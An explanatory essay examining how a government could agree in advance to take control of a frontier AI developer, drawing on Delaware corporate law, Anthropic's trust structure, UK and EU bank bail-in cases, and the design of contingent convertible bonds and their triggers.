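# Bail-in, golden shares and contingent control rights: could a state agree in advance to take control of an AI developer?

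## What a pre-agreed control right consists of

A government might one day need to take control of a company that develops frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time), and it might have only days to do so. It could rely on whatever emergency powers it has then, or it could agree terms with the company beforehand, so that nobody has to bargain over the price or who appoints the board during the emergency.

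Terms of that kind create a contingent control right. A control right is a power to decide what a company does, for instance by electing its directors or vetoing a decision, whether or not the holder owns any share of the profits. It is contingent if it takes effect only when a stated event, called the trigger, occurs. Banking and company law already contain devices that work this way, or nearly so. Four of them have been used: bank bail-in, contingent convertible bonds, government golden shares, and control of a board by a trust or foundation.

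American politicians have talked more about ownership. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares of large AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). When TIME asked President Trump about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Others, including Adam Thierer in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), oppose state control of the technology. A stake can bring a great deal of control or none, depending on the company's internal rules.

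### Who controls a company

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is incorporated in Delaware, like most large US companies, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In such a company, shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting. The board of directors manages the company or oversees the people who do, and it chooses the chief executive, who hires the staff. Apart from electing and removing directors, shareholders vote only on a few fundamental acts, such as amending the charter, according to the legal textbook *Functions And Powers Of Directors*.

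A company's charter, its founding document (in Britain, the articles of association), can alter nearly every link in that chain. The default, in the chapter that begins with Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, is one vote per share. Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* lets a charter create classes of share with full, limited or no votes instead. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees* lets it give the holders of one class the right to elect their own directors, whom the other shareholders cannot remove without cause, and give some directors more votes than others. On paper, then, a government with one share could appoint a director who outvotes the rest of the board.

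Creditors normally have no vote, but they have a contract and can sue if the company breaks it. Delaware Code's *§ 221. Voting and other rights of bondholders and debenture holders* also allows exceptions to this by letting a charter treat bondholders as shareholders for voting purposes and take away most of the shareholders' own voting rights.

A state that can appoint directors may still be unable to give them orders. A director must be a natural person, so a ministry cannot itself sit on a board, and every director owes duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. A government-appointed director might conclude that those duties forbid what the government wants. The conflict is milder in a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose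 against shareholders' financial interests. Even there, the directors answer to the purpose in the charter, which may not match what the government in power wants.

### Owning, vetoing and commanding

Intel and Anthropic show how far control of a company can be separated from ownership. In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel, the chipmaker, but received no seat on its board, CoinGape reports. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing describes two special shares that give their holders control rights. The seven co-founders hold one through a company of their own, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds the other, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Neither share carries any economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's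 *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

The public's shares, known as Class A, carry the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. If Sanders's fund held half of the Class A shares, it would have roughly 25% of that vote and no say over the directors whom the trust elects. The founders could outvote the fund even if it owned a very large part of the company's value.

Command, the power to direct what a company does, is a stronger control right than a veto, which is only a power to stop something. With the right veto, a government could block the sale of an AI developer or the release of a new model. It could not use a veto to make the company shut down a model already in service, tighten the security around its model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), or turn over computing capacity to a public body. A veto therefore doesn't help when the danger comes from something the company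 is already doing or failing to do.

Vetoes are also much easier to obtain by contract than rights to command. The founder in *Wagner v. BRP*, a 2024 Delaware case, wanted to sell most of his shares but keep control. His company agreed to get his prior written approval for a long list of actions for as long as he and his affiliates held at least 10% of the shares. The investment banker Ken Moelis had an agreement with Moelis & Co. that gave him a veto over all board decisions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The “Section 122 Revolution” and What to Do About It*. A veto that wide starts to resemble a right to command, because a company that can do nothing without one man's consent will probably bargain for it.

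A Delaware judge struck down parts of the Moelis agreement in 2024, and less than six months later legislators changed the statute. Section 122(18) now lets a company promise in a contract to seek someone's consent before specified actions, to refrain from them, or to take them (Jenner & Block, *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*). In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the shareholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). A promise to take specified actions gives its holder some command over the company, but only over the actions that the drafter thought of. A government preparing for an AI emergency has good reason to doubt that it can list them all, and control of the board would also cover the cases it didn't foresee.

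### The six terms of a draft

Take a draft of one sentence: "If the developer's models cause a catastrophe, the government may appoint a majority of the board." It reads like a complete bargain, and almost every term that the parties would later fight over is missing. A usable draft has to fix six things:

1. the trigger;
2. who finds that the trigger has occurred;
3. what power passes;
4. who receives it;
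5. what the recipient or anyone else pays;
6. how the arrangement ends.

Delaware law places few limits on the trigger. Under Delaware Code § 151, the voting powers of a class of share may depend on facts outside the charter if the charter clearly states how those facts affect them. Such facts include any event and "a determination or action by any person or body". A share can also convert into another class when a specified event happens. Nearby sections let a company issue warrants, which are rights to buy new shares from it at a fixed price, on terms that depend on outside events. The charter could therefore make the trigger a measurable event or a named official's decision.

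A trigger can be automatic, operating once a measured condition holds, or discretionary, requiring an official or other named person to decide. The best evidence on the trade-off comes from contingent convertible bonds, bank debt that turns into shares or is written off when the bank gets into trouble. Avdjiev, Kartasheva and Bogdanova (2013), in *CoCos*, describe three kinds of trigger, each of which can fail in a different way.

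- A trigger tied to the bank's accounts depends on how often the bank calculates and publishes its capital ratio, and on the quality of its internal models. It may operate late. In 2008 Citibank's regulatory ratios stayed comfortably above the required level even when the stock market valued the bank at 1% of its reported risk-weighted assets. Had it issued such bonds, even with a high trigger, they would not have absorbed any losses before the government put in capital.
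- A trigger tied to the share price avoids the accounts but invites manipulation. Bondholders who stand to receive shares may have an incentive to sell the stock short until the price falls through the threshold.
- A trigger that depends on a supervisor's judgment can override late or unreliable accounts. Unless the supervisor makes the conditions clear beforehand, nobody knows when it will operate.

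AI developers have no measure of danger comparable to a bank's capital ratio. The nearest equivalent is probably a score on a safety test. If the developer runs the test, the trigger has the same weakness as the Citibank accounts, because the result depends on how often the company tests, how strictly it scores and what it discloses. A drafter may well fall back on discretion, which makes it more important who decides whether the trigger has been met. Current American practice offers little to copy. The commitments that AI companies have made to the government contain no thresholds for failure, and no one has clarified which agency judges compliance, according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The paper, which is distrustful of executive power over AI, also points out that officials can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company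 without much justification. That objection is stronger against a right to take control of the whole company.

"Appoint a majority of the board" is also vague, because it could mean a right to nominate directors or the stronger right to elect them. According to Head Topics' account of Anthropic's filing, *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors outright, but the seventh, whose vote could break a tie, needs the consent of a board committee. The form of the right also affects how quickly the state can take control. If the trigger gives only ordinary votes, the state still has to remove the sitting directors. Where directors serve staggered terms, Delaware Code § 141 allows shareholders to remove them only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic plans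 to adopt staggered three-year terms once the founders' special stock is gone. If the state needs a shareholder meeting, the record date, which determines who may vote, must fall at least ten days before the meeting. A class of share with its own reserved seats is quicker, since a sole holder can presumably elect its directors by written consent. The new directors would then have to deal with the chief executive, because power over the board does not by itself include power to dismiss managers.

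The party that receives control need not be the state. When a contingent convertible bond converts, its holders get the shares, so a government that wanted the resulting votes would have to hold the bonds. It may not be safe for the same body to decide whether the trigger has been met and to receive control. Short-sellers of bank stock had a reason to bring about the trigger because they would profit from it, and an agency that gains control of a company by declaring an emergency has a similar incentive.

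Payment can come at the start, at the trigger, or both. Buyers of contingent convertible bonds receive a higher yield from the first day in return for the risk. If their bonds convert at the market price, which will be very low by then, existing shareholders are heavily diluted, so they try harder to keep the bank away from the trigger. A conversion price fixed in advance protects shareholders but weakens this incentive, as Avdjiev and colleagues note. A government that takes warrants in an AI developer faces the same choice. A low exercise price costs the public less and gives shareholders more reason to insist on safety, but the company will ask for more in exchange for signing.

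The agreement should provide for control to return to someone once the emergency is over. Delaware law permits this, for example through a share that the company redeems when a specified event occurs. The agreement must also keep the right from ending before the emergency. The *BRP* founder's veto lapsed if his holding fell below a set level. At Anthropic, sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, a failsafe that Anthropic included because the structure was experimental. If a company's shareholders could cancel the state's right in the same way, they would have a strong reason to do so just when the state was likely to use it.

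### The four instruments

Bail-in is a statutory power to cancel a failing bank's shares and write down its debts or turn them into new shares. The power belongs to a resolution authority, the public body that takes charge of a failing bank and reorganises it outside ordinary insolvency. The authority can use it whether or not the shareholders agree at the time.

A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, produces a similar result by contract. Its terms convert it into shares or cancel it when a trigger occurs. American regulators preferred to rely entirely on statute for this purpose, as the Reserve Bank of Australia observed in 2014, while European banks issued CoCos in large amounts.

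A golden share is a share, usually held by a government, that carries vetoes or exceptional voting rights but little or no economic value. The British government kept such shares in companies it privatized in the 1980s, mainly so it could block unwelcome buyers.

The last instrument gives a trust or foundation control of the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, set up to pursue a stated purpose rather than to benefit named people. OpenAI has a foundation in a comparable position.

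These instruments differ in how automatic they are. A CoCo can be fully automatic, but officials can usually trigger it too. In data to the end of 2015, bonds with only a discretionary trigger made up 44% of issuance by volume, and the rest had both a discretionary and a mechanical trigger, according to VoxEU's *The real consequences of CoCo issuance*. In their first decade, the bonds never absorbed losses in a bank that was still a going concern, according to *CoCos in Europe* by Martino, Nigro and Vos, and the large writedown at Credit Suisse in 2023 followed a regulator's decision. Bail-in always needs an official decision. Most golden shares have no trigger. They give the government a standing veto from the first day, which it can use when the company proposes something. Anthropic's trust gained its seats as the company reached time and fundraising milestones, which tracked the company's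 growth rather than any emergency.

None of the four was designed to give a state control of an AI firm. Bail-in and CoCos exist to make investors bear a bank's losses, and golden shares mostly let a government veto decisions. The trust at Anthropic does have influence over an AI developer's board, but its trustees are private citizens who elect their successors.

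## Transferring control by official order: bank bail-in

Bail-in gives a public authority control of a failing bank within a weekend, without a shareholder vote and normally without public money. Britain added the power to its Banking Act 2009 in 2013. In the European Union it comes from the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014, which member states wrote into their own law, and the British rules still resemble it closely. Britain's resolution authority is the Bank of England, whose *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) sets out the procedure in detail, with templates of the legal orders. When the guide came out in April 2026, the Bank of England had never carried out a bail-in, and cases elsewhere are rare.

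### Deciding that a bank has failed

Four conditions must hold before the Bank of England can act, according to the Treasury's *Banking Act 2009 Special Resolution Regime Code of Practice* (2025):

1. The bank is failing or likely to fail.
2. Nothing else that anyone is reasonably likely to do, such as arranging a private sale, would prevent the failure.
3. Using the power is necessary in the public interest.
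4. Winding the bank up would not meet the regime's objectives to the same extent.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, decides whether a bank is failing after consulting the Bank of England. The Bank of England decides everything else, after consulting the PRA, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury. This split only partly guards against an agency declaring an emergency in order to take control, because the PRA is part of the Bank of England. The euro area separates the roles more clearly. The European Central Bank normally decides whether a large bank is failing, and a different body, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), decides what to do about it.

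A bank can be failing while it is still solvent. The PRA can find that a bank is failing if it falls short of its licence conditions badly enough to justify removing the licence, and those conditions cover competent management and integrity as well as finances. In assessing them, the PRA must ignore any special financial help from the Treasury or the central bank, so a quiet rescue cannot hide the failure. The PRA can also make this finding if the bank's assets are worth less than its liabilities, or soon will be, or if it cannot pay its debts. Needing extraordinary public support is another ground, with exceptions that became important in Italy.

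The PRA does not have to consider the regime's policy objectives at this stage. The Bank of England considers them when it decides whether action is necessary. The Act does not rank the seven objectives, which include keeping critical banking services running, protecting public funds and avoiding unlawful interference with property rights. This leaves a lot to the Bank's judgment, although the Treasury describes necessity as a high test and treats insolvency as the default.

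No capital ratio obliges the Bank of England to bail in a bank. But it also has a separate power to cancel, dilute or transfer a bank's shares and write down or convert its capital instruments. It must use this power in certain defined cases, such as when the bank would otherwise no longer be viable. It did so in March 2023, when it sold Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1.

### The resolution weekend

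The Bank of England aims to have three months to prepare, though it may get much less. It lists every share and bond that it might cancel or convert, chooses an administrator and brings in an independent valuer. It also talks in confidence to the clearing systems and stock exchanges that will have to freeze the bank's securities.

The valuer estimates the losses, and so how much debt must be written down or converted into shares. If there is no time for an independent valuation, the Bank of England can carry out a provisional one, with a buffer for losses not yet identified. Final valuations come later and determine who receives how many shares. This order suits an emergency because control can change before disputes about the price are settled.

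The Bank of England transfers control by making a Bail-in Resolution Instrument, probably over a weekend. The instrument transfers all the ordinary shares to a depositary, which holds them on trust, and the old shareholders receive nothing in return. The votes on those shares pass to the administrator or to the Bank. The Bank can also use the instrument to remove directors or give them directions. Nobody has to call a meeting, wait for a record date or show cause.

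Trading in the affected securities stops at the same moment. The bank's other business has to continue, but many contracts let the other party leave if the company changes hands, so the bank could lose contracts it needs to stay open. Section 48Z of the Act prevents the takeover from triggering these clauses, as long as the bank keeps paying and delivering what it owes.

Losses follow a fixed order. Ordinary shareholders bear them first, followed by holders of Additional Tier 1 instruments (which include many CoCos), then Tier 2 instruments, then other subordinated debt, and finally other creditors whose claims the law does not exempt, such as senior bondholders. The exemptions include client assets, some claims for pay and pensions, and deposits within the compensation limit, which is now £120,000 for most accounts.

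### A worked balance sheet

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, funded by 5 of shareholders' equity, 2 of CoCos, 3 of subordinated debt, 10 of senior debt and 80 of deposits. It then loses 8 on bad loans.

| | Before | After the loss | After conversion | Share of the new equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old equity | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| CoCos | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Subordinated debt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 29% |
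| Senior debt | 10 | 10 | 5 | 71% |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| New equity | – | – | 7 | |
| Total | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100% |

The loss wipes out the equity, the CoCos and 1 of the subordinated debt. Assets and liabilities are now both 92, but a bank with no equity could not keep its licence or the confidence of its depositors. The authority therefore converts the remaining 2 of subordinated debt and then 5 of the senior debt into shares, to bring equity up to 7. If each unit of debt converts into the same number of shares (conversion at par), senior creditors own 5/7 of the bank, subordinated creditors own 2/7 and the state owns none of it.

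Conversion at par is a simplification. Once the final valuations are complete, the Bank of England sets a separate ratio of shares to debt for each class of creditor, and the ratio for a junior class can be zero.

The state has to pay to become an owner. If the government in the example spared the senior creditors and put in 5 of cash instead, equity would again be 7, and the state would hold 71% of it. Under British law, the Treasury can take a bank into temporary public ownership only as a last resort, either to deal with a serious threat to financial stability or to protect the public interest after the state has given certain kinds of help. Even then, shareholders and creditors must first have contributed at least 8% of the bank's liabilities to absorbing losses and rebuilding capital. Investors in this version would have met that requirement, having contributed 10 (the loss of 8 and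 the 2 of converted subordinated debt).

### Command without ownership

The creditors who are going to own the bank cannot vote on how it is run for the first few months. They initially receive an interim right to shares, or to the proceeds of selling them, and this right pays no interest or dividends. The Bank of England can issue the right as tradable certificates or in a non-tradable form, which is simpler to set up when preparation time is very short.

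Meanwhile, either the Bail-in Administrator, usually an individual, or the Bank of England itself controls the bank. The administrator acts under the Bank of England's control and can have some or all of the powers of the shareholders, board and senior managers.

That is a much stronger position than a government-appointed director would have, because the administrator's statutory duty is to promote the resolution objectives. The Act also protects the administrator from damages claims over anything done in good faith, with limited exceptions. The appointment should generally last no more than a year, although the Bank of England can renew it in exceptional circumstances.

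The Bank of England expects to remove senior managers whom it considers responsible for the failure. It doesn't have to remove everyone, and trying to would be unwise because someone has to keep payments moving. The administrator may run the bank alone, work alongside the existing managers or only oversee them. The Bank of England can also require directors and managers to give it the information it needs.

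Within a month, the bank's administrator, its directors or both must write a reorganisation plan that deals with the causes of the failure, which may mean selling or closing parts of the business. The Bank of England approves the plan after consulting the other regulators.

The whole period should typically last no more than six months, though a complicated case could take longer. The Bank of England then transfers the shares to the creditors. Under the Bank of England's *Executing bail-in* (2021), the previous edition of the guide, the administrator loses the voting rights once a sufficient majority of the shares has reached the new owners, or after a set period. The administrator continues to vote any unclaimed shares until a broker sells them. A creditor about to receive a large stake must notify the regulators. If the creditor does not, the PRA can withhold the voting rights until it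 has assessed the change of control. The state therefore keeps some say over who controls the bank after it gives up control itself.

Bail-in thus separates control from ownership, which an ordinary buyer of a company would get together. The authority controls the bank temporarily, and only for purposes the statute allows. Lasting ownership goes to creditors, who did not choose to become owners and may well sell.

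### "No creditor worse off"

Creditors should receive at least as much as they would have if the bank had gone into insolvency. This rule, known as "no creditor worse off", limits how the authority can divide the shares, and regulations made in 2014 provide for compensation if it gets the division wrong.

The comparison is with a liquidation that never happened, so somebody has to estimate its outcome. Suppose a liquidator of the bank in the example, selling loans in a hurry, would have raised 88 instead of 92. If the depositors all rank ahead of the senior creditors, they take 80, and the senior creditors get 8 of the 10 they are owed. After the bail-in, the senior creditors hold 5 of debt and 71% of the shares. If the market values the bank's equity at its full 7, they have 10 in all, which is more than the 8 they would have received in liquidation, so they have no grounds for complaint.

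But investors may not trust a bank that has just failed. If they value it at 40% of book value, all the shares together are worth 2.8, and the senior creditors' shares are worth 2. The senior creditors then have 7 in total. They would have received 8 in insolvency, so they are entitled to 1 in compensation. Giving them every share would have cut the shortfall to 0.2. The subordinated creditors could hardly have objected, because they would have received nothing in a liquidation. Conversion at par can therefore produce a compensation claim, even though it looks neutral.

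The rule suits a state that wants control quickly, because the authority can act first and pay compensation later. However, the amount it will owe is uncertain. A more pessimistic estimate of what would have been recovered in insolvency reduces the compensation, so it matters a good deal who appoints the valuer.

### Cyprus, Spain and Italy

None of the three best-known European cases followed this procedure exactly. The Cypriot case came before the EU directive, the Spanish case ended in an immediate sale, and the Italian case avoided resolution.

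If the bank in the example had raised 10 from large depositors instead of through senior debt, the same conversion would have made them its majority owners. That is roughly what happened at the Bank of Cyprus in 2013. The bank had few bonds to absorb its losses, and the government could not afford to rescue it. The Central Bank of Cyprus, acting as resolution authority, appointed a special administrator and an interim board. It spared insured deposits (up to €100,000) and eventually converted 47.5% of uninsured deposits into shares with a face value of nearly €4 billion.

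The Bank of Cyprus left resolution after about four months. Former depositors owned around 81% of it, and most of the rest belonged to Laiki, a failed bank whose business it had partly taken over. In September 2013 the new shareholders elected a board of sixteen, six of them Russian, because Russians had been among the largest depositors. The state had chosen who ran the bank during the emergency, but it had not planned on this board. That would be a serious weakness for a government that cares who controls a company in the long run, for example for national security reasons.

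On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank found that Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, was failing or likely to fail. Depositors were withdrawing money faster than the bank could replace it, and the finding rested on this lack of liquidity rather than on a capital ratio. A hurried provisional valuation put the bank's worth between plus €1.3 billion and minus €8.2 billion. The Single Resolution Board went ahead the next morning. It cancelled the existing shares, turned about €1.3 billion of Additional Tier 1 instruments into shares and cancelled those as well. It then converted about €0.7 billion of Tier 2 debt into new shares and sold them all to Banco Santander for one euro. Senior bondholders and depositors lost nothing, and Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to support the purchase.

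Here the creditors owned the bank only as a step in its sale, and lasting control went to a buyer the authorities had approved. The investors who had lost everything went to court, but the rulings did not undo the sale. A later valuation concluded that they would have received nothing in an insolvency either, and in 2023 the EU's General Court upheld the SRB's refusal to compensate them. In 2024, seven years after the sale, the Court of Justice held that investors should have challenged the European Commission's endorsement of the resolution scheme, not the scheme itself.

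The Italian state did become the majority owner of Monte dei Paschi di Siena, with about 68% of the bank, but it paid for its stake. It used an exception in the EU directive that allows a "precautionary" injection of capital into a bank that is still solvent, without a finding that the bank is failing. In July 2017 the Commission approved up to €5.4 billion of state money, including up to €1.5 billion to compensate small investors who had bought the bank's junior bonds. Shareholders and junior bondholders contributed another €4.3 billion through the dilution of existing shares and the conversion of junior bonds into shares.

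The stake was hard to sell. The government put in a further €1.6 billion in 2022 and began to sell down its majority only in November 2023, more than six years after the rescue. Monte dei Paschi is a real case of the cash version of the worked example. Conversion alone would have given the bank to its bondholders, and the state got its majority from the money it added.

### What had to exist beforehand

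A power to override shareholders needs a statute. Cyprus passed its resolution law on 22 March 2013, about a week before the central bank first converted deposits, so a determined parliament can do this at the last moment, though careful drafting is difficult then. When the Bank of England sold part of Dunfermline Building Society to Nationwide in 2009, the order defined "commercial loan" incorrectly and transferred a significant part of a £660 million property portfolio that everyone had meant to leave behind. The Banking Act allows the Treasury to change other legislation, even retrospectively, to make a resolution work, and the Code of Practice gives Dunfermline as an example. Parties to a private contract who made the same mistake would have to renegotiate or go to court.

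A statute can also override an unusual ownership structure. A building society belongs to its members, who have one vote each regardless of how much money they have in it. The Bank of England can convert a failing society into a company without a members' vote. The shares in a new holding company belong to the Bank, or to someone acting for it, until the Bank allocates them to the creditors.

Legislation cannot create investors who have already agreed to bear losses, and finding them takes years. British banks must maintain a minimum amount of equity and suitable debt, known as MREL (the minimum requirement for own funds and eligible liabilities). It is the sum of an amount to absorb losses and an amount to rebuild capital afterwards. For banks that the Bank of England plans to bail in, the second amount equals their minimum capital requirement. If the bank in the example had a minimum capital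 requirement of 7 and a loss-absorbing amount of 7, it would need 14 of equity and suitable debt. Without that funding, the authority would soon be converting deposits, as in Cyprus. An authority would face the same difficulty in bailing in any company with little debt, including an AI developer financed mostly by shares.

Smaller banks often lack enough of this debt. Banks that the authorities plan to sell or wind down are unlikely to have enough resources to write down or convert, according to the Treasury's *Bank Resolution Recapitalisation Bill Code of Practice draft chapter*. The *Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025* addresses this gap by letting the Bank of England require the deposit compensation scheme to put capital into a failing bank so that a buyer or a temporary "bridge bank" can take it over. The scheme recovers the money through a levy on the industry, as the PRA's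 *PS13/25* (2025) explains. The main provisions came into force on 16 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PS13/25 The PRA's implementation of the Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act* (2025). The Act doesn't relax the debt requirement for banks with a bail-in plan, because the Bank of England will not count on the new money when it sets that requirement.

The EU has gone in a similar direction. According to the SRB, a reform published in April 2026 gives authorities more options for small and mid-sized banks. The law firm De Brauw (2026) reports that the EU institutions disagreed about how freely authorities should be able to use deposit-guarantee funds outside ordinary payouts, and about how depositors should rank in insolvency. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the regulation that governs the SRB entered into force in May 2026, but most of its changes apply only from 11 May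 2028. Anyone using the European rules as a model before then needs to check which version is in effect.

The last requirement is a clause in the bonds. The Bank of England's order takes direct effect on debts under English law, but a British bank may have sold bonds under New York law, and a judge there has no automatic duty to follow an order made in London. For those bonds, the Bank of England relies on foreign authorities to recognise its action, or on a contract term in which the investor agrees in advance that the Bank may write down or convert the debt.

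Such consent doesn't settle every foreign legal question, because giving new shares to American investors can also fall under US securities law. The Bank of England designed its non-tradable interim right with those rules in mind. It obtained a letter from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) indicating that SEC staff would not recommend enforcement action if a bail-in followed the described method. The Bank's *Responding to crises* presents the letter as one way to resolve some of the international problems. Thirteen years after Britain adopted bail-in, the Bank was still working on the rest and had not yet used the tool.

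## Transferring control by contract: contingent convertible bonds

A contingent convertible bond (CoCo) relies on terms that investors accepted when they bought it, whereas bail-in overrides investors' rights. Only a CoCo that converts into shares gives its holders votes, and the number of votes depends on a conversion price usually set years earlier.

### From Flannery's proposal to Additional Tier 1

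An ordinary convertible bond lets the investor swap it for shares, which is worth doing when the company prospers. In the early 2000s the economist Mark Flannery proposed a "reverse convertible debenture", which would convert into shares automatically when a bank's capital ratio fell below a set level. Flannery wanted to calculate the ratio from the market value of the bank's shares, because accounts record losses late. The bonds would convert at the share price of the day, so an investor owed $1,000 would get $1,000 worth of shares. The bank would gain equity without selling new shares during a panic.

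Readers of the Interfluidity blog post *Follow-up to "Continuous Bankruptcy"* compared a similar design to the "death spiral" convertibles of the late 1990s. Those securities converted at a discount to the recent share price, so a falling price meant more new shares, and the prospect of that dilution could push the price down further. *Death Spiral Convertibles* (Hillion and Vermaelen, 2001) examined all 487 issues announced before August 1998 and concluded that the securities deserved their reputation, since investors who bought the issuers' ordinary shares lost money. Companies that agree to such terms are often desperate, so some of those shares would probably have fallen anyway.

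Lloyds Banking Group made the first large issue of CoCos in November 2009. It offered holders of its older bonds "enhanced capital notes", which would convert into ordinary shares at a fixed price if its core Tier 1 ratio fell below 5%. By 2014 regulators had tightened the definition of capital, and the notes did not help Lloyds in that year's stress test because it would have failed the test before they converted. Lloyds argued that this entitled it to redeem the notes early, which saved it a lot of interest. Some holders sued, and in 2016 the UK Supreme Court sided with Lloyds by three votes to two. A trigger based on a regulatory measure can stop being useful when the regulator changes the measure, so the contract needs to provide for such changes.

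Most CoCos today are Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which banks issue to meet part of their capital requirements under Basel III, the 2010 international standard. An AT1 bond has no maturity date. Lengwiler, Rishabh and Watter (2026) explain in *Stärkung der Recovery-Fähigkeit von Schweizer Banken*, an article on making Swiss banks better able to rescue themselves, that holders have no right to demand repayment and that the bank can skip interest payments, though it then cannot pay dividends either. UBS commissioned the article, and Watter represents UBS in the Credit Suisse litigation described below.

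AT1 bonds normally have two triggers. The first is mechanical and is met when the bank's common equity (broadly, ordinary shares and retained profits) falls below a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Basel requires that percentage to be at least 5.125%, and many bonds use 7%. The second is the supervisor's judgment that the bank is no longer viable. This trigger can come from the bond's terms or from a statute with the same effect.

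Large banks must hold far more equity than 7%, so a bank that reaches the mechanical trigger has already been breaching its requirements for some time. Lengwiler and his co-authors think the trigger comes much too late. They propose that banks offer bondholders a voluntary exchange into shares earlier, on terms that dilute existing shareholders. They also expect that making the exchange voluntary would avoid lawsuits.

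### How many votes a conversion confers

Suppose a company has N shares with one vote each, and its bonds have a face value of F and convert at a price of C per share. The bondholders receive F/C new shares. Their fraction of the votes is therefore:

(F/C) / (N + F/C)

For a company with 1 billion existing shares and $1 billion of bonds, the results are as follows.

| Conversion price (C) | New shares | Bondholders' share of the votes |
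|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 2 billion | 66.7% |
| $1 | 1 billion | 50% |
| $2 | 500 million | 33.3% |
| $5 | 200 million | 16.7% |
| $10 | 100 million | 9.1% |

The bondholders get a majority only if F is greater than C times N, which means the face value of the bonds must exceed the value of all the existing shares at the conversion price. At $10 a share, the company in the table would need more than $10 billion of bonds.

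Existing AT1 bonds would seldom meet this condition. According to Lengwiler and colleagues, banks base the conversion price on the share price when they issue the bonds. If the shares in the table trade at $10 at issue and $1 in the crisis, holders of $1 billion of bonds receive shares worth $100 million and 9.1% of the votes. Conversion at the crisis price would give them half the votes.

Converting at the market price would give a state a majority stake in an AI developer only if the company's existing shares were worth less than the bonds. A bank in trouble may well reach that point, but an AI developer could become dangerous because its models are very capable, and its share price might then be at a record high. For the state to get a majority in that case, the parties would have to agree at the start on a conversion price far below the market price. Existing shareholders would see this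 as giving the company away if the trigger were ever reached, and they would demand a lot in return.

The formula also assumes that all shares carry equal votes. At a company like Anthropic, even a large block of converted shares would give their holder no say over the directors whom the trust elects.

The company must also be able to create the new shares. The AT1 bonds that UBS issued in November 2023 were to be written down if triggered before its shareholders had authorised enough shares for a conversion. The shareholders gave that authorisation in April 2024. If a state signs an agreement before the shareholders have authorised the shares, it has to ask them later, and they may refuse.

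A write-down cancels the bonds without issuing new shares, so the bank's shareholders keep their votes and their control. The board therefore has little reason to raise new equity early, because that would dilute shareholders and a write-down would not. A government that held write-down bonds in an AI developer would lose its money when the trigger occurred and get nothing in return.

### When the trigger changes the price

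A share price reacts within seconds, while a capital ratio can be months old. But if conversion changes what a share is worth, the price depends partly on whether traders expect conversion. Sundaresan and Wang (2015) showed in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* that the same facts can then be consistent with more than one share price, or with none.

Take a bank with assets of 110, senior debt of 90, a CoCo of 10 and a single share. The CoCo converts into three new shares if the share price falls to 8 or below.

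- If traders expect no conversion, the share is worth 110 − 90 − 10 = 10. This is above 8, so the CoCo does not convert.
- If traders expect conversion, the CoCo debt disappears and four shares divide the remaining 20, so each is worth 5. This is below 8, so the CoCo converts.

Either expectation proves correct. The bank's business is the same in both cases, but in the second the old shareholder has lost half of her money and the bondholders have 75% of the votes. On these terms, both outcomes are possible whenever assets are above 108 and no more than 122.

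Terms more generous to the shareholder cause the opposite problem. Suppose the CoCo converts into half a share and assets are 107. Without conversion, the share is worth 7, which is low enough to trigger conversion. But conversion would raise its value to 17/1.5, or about 11.3, which is too high to trigger it, so no price is consistent with the rule.

The ambiguity disappears if the CoCo converts into 1.25 shares, which are worth 10 at the trigger price. Conversion at that price then transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders, and the share price falls to 8 only when assets fall to 108. Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a unique price requires terms under which conversion transfers no value. Such terms are hard to write into a real contract because the bond's market value changes. Requiring them would also rule out terms that punish shareholders for letting the bank get into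 trouble.

Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, replied that the problem mostly comes from assuming that trading happens only at a few separate moments. When trading is continuous, the price adjusts as the trigger approaches, and a change of mind among traders cannot make it jump from 10 to 5. They found that an equilibrium exists if conversion hurts shareholders, and that under further conditions it is the only one. In the example, the share price would slide to 8 as assets fell to 122, the point at which a share is worth 8 after conversion. In a correction to Sundaresan and Wang's article, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) also found that a unique equilibrium can exist on terms that favour the bondholders.

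These replies strengthen the case for market triggers, but they depend on smooth trading. Prices can jump on overnight news, for example, and a private company's shares may change hands only every few months. The replies therefore offer little reassurance about triggers for a developer that has not listed its shares.

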